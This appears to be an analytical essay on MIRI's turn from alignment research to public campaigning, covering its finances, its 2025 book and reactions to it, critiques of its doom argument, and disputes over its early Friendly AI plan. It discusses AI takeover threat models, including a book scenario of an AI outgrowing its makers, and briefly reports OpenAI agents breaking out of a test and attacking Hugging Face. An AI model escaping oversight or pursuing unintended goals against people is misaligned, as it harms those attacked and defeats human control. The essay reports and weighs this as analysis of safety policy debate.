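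In a short briefing on extinction risk dated September 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" superintelligence within the next year or two, and would be surprised if superintelligence were still several decades away. In a later version, *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI is more definite, writing that it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if superintelligence were more than twenty years away.

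The turn to politics has changed what MIRI spends its money on much more than how much it spends. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, which is within the range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million that it spent each year from 2019 to 2024. It spent the most in 2020, when it was still a research institute. Its middle projection for 2026 was about $8 million, though it thought spending could exceed $10 million if it grew quickly.

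| Projected spending for 2026 | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | $2.6 million |
| Outreach | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| Research | $2.1 million | $0.2 million | $2.3 million |

(MIRI rounded its figures, so the rows do not all add up exactly.) "Research" in this table mostly means the work of the Technical Governance Team. MIRI still pays for a small amount of alignment research, but its agent foundations researchers left in 2024. In its newsletter that June, MIRI (2024) said it had decided that parting ways made the most sense. A surprised reader pointed out that a pause is only useful if people do something with the extra time, and thought MIRI could at least have sponsored the research, even if it no longer fitted the institute's main purpose. This complaint is reasonable, because by MIRI's own account somebody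 will have to learn how to build superintelligence safely before the halt can end. MIRI would presumably answer that the research will be worthless if there is no halt.

MIRI's contacts with governments are harder to measure. Most of this work has fallen to Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers. The governance team joined the working groups that helped draft the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025. In late 2025 Bourgon was invited to testify before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher was invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification. MIRI said in an appeal for donations that people in government and at think tanks found the team's papers useful, but it did not name those people.

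MIRI also had not found a reliable way to tell which of its communications worked. In the same appeal, its list of people it still needed to hire included someone to measure how effective different arguments were. The appeal raised just over $1.8 million, well short of its $6 million target, though it secured all the matching funds on offer. In the comments under *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee admitted that past results could not help donors much in judging the new projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never done before. The employee offered the book as the nearest comparison available.

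### From explaining to campaigning

In 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and to use what it already had to help other people who were warning their own audiences. For instance, it promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others, for which two MIRI staff members gave interviews. The film's team told MIRI that the documentary had sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days in cinemas.

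MIRI also started AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary seven days a week. This is wave content in Duleba's sense, but it covers a wider range than she described. Besides extinction, the writers cover jobs, robots, privacy and "slop" (low-quality AI output). MIRI hopes these subjects will attract people who then become more willing to listen to its view of the long-term risks. The channel uses the familiar political method of starting with what the audience already cares about, but it does not soften MIRI's view.

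MIRI's grass-roots work has moved further from its 2024 plan. By 2026, MIRI was asking visitors to its website to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington. The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge, so nobody has to fear marching with only a few dozen others. MIRI has kept closer to the plan in its use of Yudkowsky's fame, apart from the publicity for the book. The media highlights in its newsletter for the second quarter of 2026 were an opinion piece in the Washington newspaper *The Hill* and appearances by Soares and Bourgon.

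Like most US charities, MIRI has 501(c)(3) tax status, so the law bars it from supporting or opposing candidates for office. It may urge lawmakers to pass or reject particular legislation, or ask the public to do so, but this lobbying can only be a limited part of its work. Explaining a danger and publishing policy research generally do not count as lobbying. Duleba could therefore ask readers to vote with AI risk in mind, but MIRI could not campaign to unseat a senator who blocked a treaty.

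Politicians became much more interested in autumn 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. MIRI responded with a post titled "Meeting the moment", declaring that the global conversation on AI had begun. Soares said that he used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but that about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one representative that autumn. They asked him how much time was left and what they should do. (The blogger thezvi quoted this in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* from *Intelligencer*, *New York* magazine's news and politics section.) This is only Soares's own account of one meeting, but the governance team's packages are supposed to answer the lawmakers' second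 question.

MIRI's largest appeal to the public that autumn was the *Do not accept* campaign, which imitates the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. The website lists terms that AI companies have supposedly imposed on everyone, including "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone", and asks visitors to sign a refusal. MIRI made the campaign with the creative agency Don't Panic. According to rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, MIRI planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York.

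rcc was glad that MIRI was investing in such a campaign but doubted that the film would convince newcomers. It does not define superintelligence, a term that viewers might confuse with President Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI. It also gives no reason why superintelligence would threaten the things people love. The film makes viewers feel that extinction would be bad, rcc argued, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose something that they have no reason to connect with it. Another reader, Caleb Biddulph, thought the film was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. Under Duleba's plan a short film does not have to contain the whole argument, because the website can supply it. It does have to make people curious enough to visit the website, and rcc did not expect that it would.

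### Is MIRI's case too vague to justify a shutdown?

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy made a more basic criticism, that MIRI's case may not be strong enough to justify its demands. The commenter put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century below 20 per cent, and wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80 per cent without a global pause.

The commenter complained that MIRI argues informally, with analogies and metaphors, which makes its claims hard to pin down. In the commenter's summary, MIRI expects a single AI to improve itself until it can do almost anything physically possible. It also expects this AI to have long-term aims almost unrelated to those its developers tried to give it, and to kill everyone. The commenter argued that anyone who can be confident of all this should also be able to make new predictions about the years before the catastrophe,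 so that others can test the theory. The commenter knew of no major prediction of this kind that MIRI had got right in 20 years, and thought it premature to shut down a whole field on the basis of this theory.

Yudkowsky's usual answer is that it is easier to predict where something will end than how it will get there. The commenter called this a "cop-out", but another reader defended it by pointing out that scientists can make reasonable climate predictions for 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead.

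A third reader thought the example supported the critic. People who predict the climate of 2100 nearly always have predictions for 2040 and 2070 as well, and it would be suspicious if they did not. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then. So a theory about how things end should predict some of what happens before the end, though it need not predict all of it.

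The best reply came from someone who compared superintelligence to flight. Long before anyone had built a working flying machine, Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly, because birds showed that flight was physically possible. He was right, although his designs were wrong. Human beings likewise show that intelligence is physically possible. This is a good argument that somebody could eventually build superintelligence, but it does not show that the result would kill everyone. Leonardo was also about four centuries early, and a government deciding on a halt needs a better idea of the timing.

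MIRI's briefings offer little that could soon test its theory. MIRI says it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" superintelligence within two years, but that statement would not be contradicted if none appeared. Its later claim, that it would be surprised if superintelligence took more than twenty years, could be proved wrong only after twenty years. The attack on Hugging Face is more useful to MIRI, and the campaign website presents it as evidence that AI is already escaping human control. Yet many people who expect AI to go well would also have predicted that agents would sometimes break the rules, so the attack does not clearly favour MIRI's theory over theirs.

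The argument has continued since the book came out. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the same complaint in their essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the book's critics. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a copy of the essay with a reader's notes, shows that they chose the book because it came closer than anything else to a standard statement of the case. They also have a personal stake, since they were answering critics who say that their work at the company Mechanize will destroy the world.

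A lack of tested predictions is a good reason to doubt a probability above 80 per cent, but it does not show that the risk is small. Whether a halt is worth it also depends on what people would lose by waiting. The 2024 commenter expected AI to be very good for people alive today and so thought the loss would be large. People would lose much less from an off-switch, because it would not stop anything until governments used it. Even someone who shares the commenter's estimate of the risk could reasonably want one.

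## What did MIRI's 2025 book show about the public's readiness?

The short book in Duleba's plan became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which Little, Brown published in the United States on 16 September 2025. It was MIRI's biggest attempt until then to put its case bluntly to ordinary readers, so the response is some evidence of whether they were ready for it. "Ready" could mean that people will listen, be persuaded, or act. A full hall at a talk shows that people will listen, but not that they were persuaded.

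Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of designing their inner workings, developers cannot read a system's goals or choose them directly. They compare training with evolution, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* calls this analogy a cautionary tale. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but it did so by giving them desires for things like sex and status, and many people now use contraception. Similarly, a system trained to please its users could end up wanting something nobody intended. A superintelligence with such goals would have no use for people and would want the resources they live on. People would lose the conflict,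 and developers would get no second attempt.

The authors propose a strict version of MIRI's halt. They want the leading countries to sign a treaty that bans further progress in AI, including research into more efficient training, and puts large collections of chips under inspection, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Book Review* (2025). Clara Collier writes in *More Was Possible* (2025) that no one could own more than eight of the most powerful chips available in 2024 without monitoring, whereas companies use tens of thousands for a frontier training run. If a rogue state went ahead, the treaty's members would bomb its data centres as a last resort, even if it threatened nuclear retaliation. The ban would last for decades, and the authors suggest using some of that time to enhance human intelligence. For now, they ask leaders to signal that they are open to a treaty, and everyone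 else to talk about the danger, protest and vote.

### Why Soares thought the time was right

About two and a half months before the book came out, Soares (2025) wrote in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that he had noticed his message starting to work, for example in private meetings with elected officials in Washington. He went back to Yudkowsky and said the time was right. He hoped that a successful book and a media tour would make public a conversation that some officials were already having in private.

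One of Soares's examples was a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AI systems might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself until it wiped out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares could not share all the details of such dinners, which makes them hard to judge. People had told him that elected officials probably just tell supporters what they want to hear. A politician dining with people worried about extinction loses little by agreeing with them. Flattery is a weaker explanation for this dinner, because the official went much further than the other guests. But this was one official, and Soares chose which dinners to write about.

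### The endorsements

The replies to MIRI's requests for endorsements are better evidence, because the endorsements are public and Soares said roughly whom MIRI had asked.

| People approached | How they responded |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (seven, as Soares remembered it) | Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there was no time |
| Famous people whom MIRI emailed without an introduction, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
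| People MIRI could reach through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Almost all thought the issue important, and most endorsed the book |
| Media personalities who don't usually endorse books | Many invited the authors onto their shows instead |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book in private |

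Soares thought this was "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready to hear about the danger if someone speaks to them bluntly. The obvious problem is selection. A reader commenting on Bourgon's *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compared endorsements with job references. A job applicant has only a few former employers to choose from, so even a reference the applicant picked is informative. Someone promoting a book can ask a great many people and print only the favorable replies, and most of those people are in no position to know whether the book is right.

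The number of people MIRI asked therefore matters. Suppose one prominent person in ten would praise any well-written book about a disaster. A publisher who asked 70 of them could expect seven endorsements, enough to fill a back cover but meaningless as evidence. A publisher who asked only seven would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting five or more. The national security group is the most informative row in the table because it is the only one for which Soares gave the total number asked. He could not have given totals for the others, because MIRI's record of its attempts had "devolved into chaos".

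Seven is still a small sample. If MIRI had drawn the seven at random from all such professionals, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who would praise the book strongly would run from about 29 to 96 per cent. Someone at MIRI said in the same comments that it had instead mostly chosen people whose endorsement would be useful, rather than people it knew would like the book. This person would have expected several of the eventual endorsers, including Bernanke and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, to disagree strongly. That makes the sample less biased than a list of friends, although the person reported this expectation only after the praise had arrived. They also admitted that some people who never answered might have read the book and disliked it.

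Another reader pointed out that people in AI safety had tried for years to get similar endorsements for their projects and failed. The reader considered the endorsements extremely weak evidence that the book was correct, but real evidence that the Overton window had moved. Comparing them with earlier attempts is a good way to account for selection, because the people behind those attempts would also have picked out the favourable replies. The comparison would be more convincing with figures for the earlier failures. It is also imperfect because few of those projects probably had a major publisher.

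The endorsements are more cautious than their number suggests. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but said this might be a failure of his imagination. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that readers need not agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions to find it thought-provoking. Of the four security professionals whom Bourgon quoted, only Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear adviser in the Obama administration, accepted that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. He called for "collective and effective action" by governments, and another asked for guardrails, but none of the four mentioned a halt. Their statements are good evidence that serious people will listen to MIRI, but much weaker evidence that it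 has persuaded them.

All four had also left government. Bourgon wrote that many of the serving officials and staff he had spoken to declined to comment publicly, often despite praising the book in private. Soares said that none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately were willing to endorse it publicly yet. They may have agreed with the book but feared looking foolish, as MIRI believed, or they may have just been polite to visitors who had given them a copy. Either way, they judged that public support was not worth the political risk, and MIRI needs them to pass laws.

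### Sales, interviews and reviews in the press

MIRI worked hard to get the book onto the bestseller lists. It encouraged supporters to pre-order and held a question-and-answer session with Soares for those who had. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) reminded supporters that pre-orders and first-week sales count together, and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas presents. But MIRI advised them not to buy copies purely to inflate the figures. It also wrote discussion questions for reading groups and considered giving the groups copies. Some time before publication, a supporter urging others to order reported about 5,000 pre-orders.

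The book entered the *New York Times* lists at number seven for combined print and electronic nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction. In the comments on *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post, a reader asked what this signified, given that the book had few Amazon reviews. Another replied that bookshops pay attention to the list when they decide what to stock. A place on the list can therefore increase demand as well as reflect it, which is why MIRI cared about it. But the ranking is a rather poor measure of public interest, because a few thousand committed supporters buying in the same week can lift a book's position, and it doesn't show how many copies strangers bought. According to *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

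The interviews reached many more people than the book could have. By December the authors had appeared on CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS and on several large podcasts, and MIRI put the total views in the millions. Soares was also a guest on *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2025) called the launch "a success" and listed admirers as politically different as Bannon and the actress Whoopi Goldberg. This range is encouraging for MIRI because it suggests that neither side in American politics had yet come to see the warning as the other side's cause.

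Newspapers and magazines reviewed the book widely but disagreed about it. David Shariatmadari wrote in *The Guardian* that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times* in London, found the authors' claims credible and could see no way to avoid the outcome they predicted, though he hoped they were wrong. In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that the authors were earnest but had failed to make a scientific case based on evidence. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found the argument compelling to read but fatally flawed, and wanted people to focus on problems such as climate change instead.

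Some reviewers ended up in between. Steven Levy, in *Wired*, thought the authors' scenarios too bizarre to be true but could not be sure they were wrong. He thought their plan to prevent the catastrophe was even less likely to happen than the catastrophe. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. In December, Kraus (2025) reviewed it for *Lawfare*, a national security and law site, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. That review at least brought the book before the kind of adviser MIRI hoped to reach.

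MIRI had once doubted that more public outreach would achieve much. In 2025, major broadcasters and newspapers discussed its most extreme claim, which the book's title stated plainly. This is strong evidence that people will listen. However, reviewers read books for a living, so their attention may not reflect the public's, and several rejected the argument after considering it closely.

### Were readers persuaded?

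In a discussion before the book came out, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling possibly misaligned AI systems, expected it to persuade almost no sceptic who had already expressed views on the subject. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt expected such people's views to shift only slightly more than that, but thought the book was meant for readers who had not considered the question before. Another commenter argued that this describes most people, including most powerful people. Greenblatt replied that a good deal still depends on a smaller group with settled opinions, such as Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Bill Gates.

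Shlegeris, a former colleague of the authors, reviewed the book when it was published. He thought its first two parts were the best explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, and would happily recommend it to them. But the book's argument did not convince him, because he thought the authors slid from claiming that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's methods, in a world like today's, to claiming that everyone would die whoever built it and whenever they did. The second claim follows from the first only if nothing likely to change in the meantime would make enough difference. By the time anyone can build superintelligence, researchers may have worked for years with AI systems that are powerful but not overwhelmingly so, and may have seen them misbehave and learned how to stop it. Shlegeris wanted people to concentrate on using those opportunities,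 and complained that the authors hardly discussed them.

Collier, reviewing the book for *Asterisk*, a magazine associated with effective altruism, made a related criticism. She argued that the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt makes most sense if AI jumps quickly from below human ability to far above it, since more continuous progress would allow several attempts. She found only two sentences about this jump in the introduction and no real defence of it. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a jump, but Collier did not see how he could otherwise be so certain. She also thought the proposed limit of eight chips made sense only to someone who accepted nearly all of MIRI's beliefs about superintelligence.

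Alexander was the most sympathetic of these reviewers, though he put the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent. He disliked the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI called Sable suddenly becomes much more capable when its makers run it on all their chips at once. He thought the authors had invented a technology that conveniently made their expectations come true. He also wanted less about how inspectors would enforce a treaty and more about how to get countries to sign one. The discussion of enforcement reminded him of socialists deciding who will have which job after the revolution. Still, he would recommend the book to ordinary people as an introduction.

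These critics can judge whether the argument is sound, but they can't tell us whether it persuades the public. Collier wrote that she could not begin to guess whether newcomers would find it convincing, and Shlegeris admitted that he was not very good at predicting how they would react. Both had spent years on these debates, so a gap in the argument that bothers them may never occur to someone new to it. Senators' technical advisers, who are part of MIRI's audience, may still notice it.

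Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, thought that persuading people of the book's view could even do harm. MIRI's Rob Bensinger responded to his short review in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill explained his reasoning in the comments. He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not overwhelming, and favours doing many things at once that each help a little. He thinks readers who believe that only a decades-long international ban can save them might neglect those measures, support a dangerous concentration of power over AI to get the ban, or decide that it will never happen and give up.

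MacAskill had one real case in mind. The year before, he had tried to interest a potential donor in AI safety. The donor took the risk of a takeover very seriously and could have doubled all philanthropic spending on the field, but he or she thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered this a dumb idea because it would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was largely to blame, in which case its plain demand to stop AI may have cost the field a great deal of money. This anecdote comes from before the book and deserves about as much weight as the one about Soares's dinner, where a politician agreed with plain talk of extinction. Overall, MacAskill described himself as "pretty agnostic" about whether it was good for the world that Yudkowsky and Soares were promoting their view.

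MacAskill was closer to MIRI on policy than this suggests. He said it would be extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI down, which is much of what MIRI means by an off-switch. He objected to the halt. In his review, which a commenter quoted in the LessWrong copy of the discussion, he had called it extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful, since stopping the leading developers could give others time to catch up. Bensinger had taken the review to mean that MacAskill saw little wrong with the present situation. When Shlegeris corrected him, Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident, but said that reviewers who agreed with MIRI about monitoring chips and the recklessness of AI companies ought to tell their readers so. Shlegeris replied that the authors had chosen to emphasise the much stronger claim that doom is nearly certain, so critics were right to respond to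 that. He has a point, and it matters for judging the book's success, because a reader who finishes it believing in a 10 per cent risk has rejected its thesis but may well now support an off-switch.

To find out whether the book changes minds, someone would have to compare people who read it with similar people who did not. For example, a researcher could randomly assign 500 of 1,000 people to read a chapter of it and the rest to read a chapter on something else, then ask everyone a month later whether they support a treaty. If 40 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second said yes, the chapter probably explains the ten-point difference. Sales and endorsements don't show whether the book changes minds, because people who buy a book with this title are often worried already. MIRI reported in December that strangers and friends had become much more aware of the danger, but those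 people had also spent another year using AI and reading about it in the news.

The public may not need much persuading that AI is bad. Alexander wrote that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI were against it, and that most expected it to harm them personally. He wondered whether the right book could turn this hostility into a demand to stop. But opponents' reasons include jobs, cheating in schools and the wealth of billionaires, and few of their reasons concern extinction. Such people could support a halt without accepting the book's argument. They might also be content with a law that protected their jobs but did nothing about the race to superintelligence.

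### Did legislators act on it?

Before publication, Soares had written that there was "a real chance" politicians, journalists and ordinary people would be taking extinction from AI seriously by the end of 2025. In its fundraising appeal of 1 December, MIRI wrote that news coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of a rogue superintelligence. It also wrote that its conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year before, and that various members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. But MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect confidently, and wrote that it "remains to be seen" how much of this would lead to action.

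That assessment is fair, and more modest than "a success". MIRI did not name the members of Congress or point to a bill, vote or speech the book had inspired. The members' comments are what a politician might say to any author, so they add little to the private praise MIRI had already received in the summer. Even on a generous reading, the members had only begun to think differently and were far from asking other countries to sign a treaty.

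Soares told *Intelligencer* that by the autumn of 2026, members of Congress were much keener to meet him. A year earlier, he could not get a single member to endorse the book in public. The 2026 meetings were private, so they do not show that members would support him openly. They also came after the attack on Hugging Face, and the book may have mattered mainly because it had made Soares someone they knew to call.

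## What does MIRI now admit about its earlier years?

MIRI readily admits on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", meaning that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment. Because a sensible plan can also fail, this is a smaller admission than saying that MIRI chose the wrong work, or that it should have gone to the public and to governments years earlier.

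### Three kinds of admission

MIRI's most complete admission is about its original goal of speeding up AI. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon attributed this goal to Yudkowsky's mistaken belief about intelligence and morality. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, an academic history, gives a milder account, in which the founding mission was to build safe advanced AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls looking back in late 2002 at AI designs he had proposed in 1997. Another would-be AI builder, on realising a similar mistake, had exclaimed that he was a villain who had almost destroyed the world, a reaction Yudkowsky considered a trap.

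MIRI also admits that it underestimated how receptive the public and policymakers would be to arguments about extinction. Bourgon wrote this in the update and described their responses as "pretty reasonable". He thanked Soares and Rob Bensinger for their thoughts on the post, so it is probably close to their views too. He added that MIRI's past outreach had mostly been to technical audiences who might do relevant research, but he presented this as background and did not call it a mistake.

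The third admission is about other people's silence. In the May 2024 communications strategy, Duleba asked readers to start talking to friends and family, and wrote that many people "in the know" had largely kept silent over the years or had talked only to other insiders. She did not say that MIRI had kept silent, although what Bourgon had described four months earlier was close to talking only to insiders.

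None of these three documents says that MIRI should have gone public before 2023. The history on MIRI's website attributes the change to a much wider discussion of extinction that it says ChatGPT's success started. Readers can accept this as a reason for changing course in 2023 whether they think MIRI was right to hold back until then or wrong all along.

In a more recent statement by Aaron Scher, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, MIRI says it has warned about extinction for over two decades and that the danger has become known in the policy world "only recently". Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter was a blunt warning, but when the White House asked for advice in 2016, MIRI did not mention extinction and recommended against broad regulation. Policymakers were slow to learn of the danger partly because MIRI did not tell them plainly when they asked. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024)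 more accurately dates a "new wave of public outreach" to early 2023.

MIRI's attitude to its own past may explain why these admissions go no further. Bourgon wrote that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, MIRI should "just ditch" it and move on. This makes it easier to change course, but it gives nobody a reason to work out whether the old strategy was a mistake at the time or only became one later. MIRI says on its website that its priority is to use the lessons it has learned, but doesn't list them. A reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter raised the idea of a postmortem on the 2013 decision to concentrate on technical research. One MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves, has since defended the agent foundations work that followed that decision as "a slam dunk at the time".

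### Does MIRI's surprise show that it should have spoken sooner?

MIRI's most damaging admission may be that it underestimated the public in 2023. It cut back outreach in 2013 partly because it thought more outreach might not achieve much, and it may have been underestimating the public then too. It also had little evidence to go on, since it had spent most of its time talking to technical people.

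The good response is hard to interpret because it came only months after ChatGPT's release. People may have listened because they are generally reasonable about such warnings, or because they had just used a machine that could hold a conversation. The invented numbers below show how much MIRI could learn from its surprise.

| What the public is like | MIRI's belief beforehand | Chance of a good response in 2023 | MIRI's belief afterwards |
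|---|---|---|---|
| Would have listened at any time | 10% | 90% | 21% |
| Listens only after using capable AI | 30% | 90% | 64% |
| Will not listen | 60% | 10% | 14% |

The last column is each belief multiplied by the chance of a good response, then divided by the sum of those products, 42 per cent. (The results are rounded.) MIRI starts out expecting a bad response, as it says it did. After a good one, it should mostly give up the idea that the public will not listen, and it should think it about twice as likely as before that people would have listened at any time. But it should still think it three times as likely that people needed to see capable AI first, because a good response was equally likely under both explanations.

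Only evidence from before ChatGPT could distinguish between the two explanations. If the reasonable non-specialists Yudkowsky mentioned in *TIME* had heard about the risk before ChatGPT's release, their reactions suggest that people would have listened earlier, but Bourgon does not give dates. The White House's lack of concern in 2016 is weak evidence that they would not have, because MIRI had not asked for much.

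A receptive public would also weaken only part of the earlier case for restraint. Neither MIRI's belief that others would do the outreach better nor Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about a single defector depends on how the public reacts to a warning. But MIRI's surprise does show that it was too sure, on thin evidence, of how people would react. It could have learned something about this by writing a few plain articles for general readers, without giving up its research.

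### Did MIRI say too much?

Some people have the opposite regret, because they think early talk of powerful AI from Yudkowsky and MIRI encouraged others to build it. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, makes five charges against MIRI's plan, in about 2013, to build a "Friendly AI" before anyone else built an unfriendly one. One is that the plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

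His main example is Shane Legg, who first heard of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel. Wei Dai looked online for Yudkowsky's reasons for the introduction but could not find them. He gave no comparable story about OpenAI.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that Wei Dai had run together two separate decisions: trying to build a Friendly AI, and telling people loudly that superintelligence was coming and was dangerous. MIRI could have done either without the other. Byrnes doubted that the first had sped up the race much. He guessed that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, had seen MIRI as a safety organisation that would never build anything powerful, and so had no reason to try to beat it. (Byrnes said that he was not around at the time, and that about a quarter of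 his comment was devil's advocacy.)

Byrnes pointed out that the talk in 2000 fits neither decision, because Yudkowsky did not yet believe AI was dangerous. If the talk led Legg to AGI, the harm came from enthusiasm, not from a warning. So the best-documented part of the story is a poor argument against warning the public. The introduction to Thiel is harder to excuse, because by then MIRI had been working on alignment for years.

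Warnings about AI can still have the same effect as enthusiasm for it, because they also draw attention to how powerful it could become. Byrnes accepted that, at first sight, there was a strong case that publicity about the danger had brought superintelligence closer. The publicity had also helped to create the field of alignment. He had mixed feelings about whether it had done more good than harm, but leaned towards publicity on principle, because he thought it good by default to tell people when their lives are at risk.

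Wei Dai suggested as early as 2004 that MIRI might do more good by putting more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". He complains that MIRI combined its warning with a plan to build the thing it was warning about. If he is right, MIRI could have avoided much of the harm by warning people and telling them that nobody should build it.

He also claimed that the plan made it very difficult for people calling for a pause to attract attention and money. In the discussion below the post, a commenter found this plausible but asked for examples. The closest is a rival idea, to raise human intelligence first and delay AI in the meantime. Wei Dai recalled that Justin Shovelain's work on this had seemed to be gaining momentum and then faded. Wei Dai said he would be surprised if Yudkowsky's optimism about building a Friendly AI had nothing to do with that, but admitted that he had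 no direct evidence. Another commenter suggested that people did not fund such work because they wrongly assumed MIRI was already doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares now favour enhancing human intelligence before anyone attempts alignment, so MIRI may have crowded out an idea that is now part of its own plan.

### Was MIRI really planning to build the AI itself?

Wei Dai originally described MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world" in order to reduce existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected strongly. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and as he remembered it, they were trying to make progress on alignment, build a field of researchers, and improve the judgment of the people who would make important decisions. He thought trying to take over the world was very different from saying what somebody with legitimate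 authority should do with a very powerful AI. Wei Dai changed the wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI".

A transcript from the period supports an account between these two, in which MIRI was preparing for either itself or a like-minded group to build the AI and had not settled which. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting that Karnofsky called because he, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei often told one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. Yudkowsky told them that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching a careless AI project decades later and handing it results that would make its system safe. He said the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but it did have to happen in a project far more worried about safety than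 any he could see at the time.

The transcript also helps explain MIRI's restraint. Yudkowsky thought developers had to design an AI to be safe from the start. Steinhardt pointed out that this approach needs the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because somebody has to persuade the developers to adopt it. A group that builds the AI itself avoids most of that persuasion. Yudkowsky said the community MIRI was gathering was meant mainly to do research, not to influence others. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had other reasons to favor technical work. He thought it attracted very intelligent people and academic interest more easily than strategy research did. He also thought nobody else would start on it, whereas other groups had taken over MIRI's earlier work on strategy and community-building.

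The transcript deserves more weight than people's memories. Habryka acknowledged that the plan might date from before he knew MIRI, and that he understood much less about the four or five years in which it kept its research confidential. Rereading the old discussions made him more convinced that some people had argued for going ahead and building the AI. Wei Dai remarked that it now took hard-to-find evidence to establish what everyone on LessWrong had known 12 years earlier. A commenter under MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations described Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger from around 2016 to 2018, but later found the old messages. In January 2026 the commenter added a note saying that they had misremembered important details and that readers should treat the account as unreliable.

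### Was it a bad plan at the time?

Wei Dai argued that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, which challenges the usual defence that nobody could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying. In Dai's view, MIRI would have been relying on its own new and controversial answers to questions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A small team also could not have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem. Launching the AI would therefore have been reckless, and the plan was pointless if the team was too cautious to launch it. Success would also have given power over the whole world to a few people whom most of the world would not have trusted with it.

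People raised some of this at the time. The 2013 LessWrong post *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* compared MIRI's task with past attempts to solve philosophical problems, and argued from this that a team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the questions it would face.

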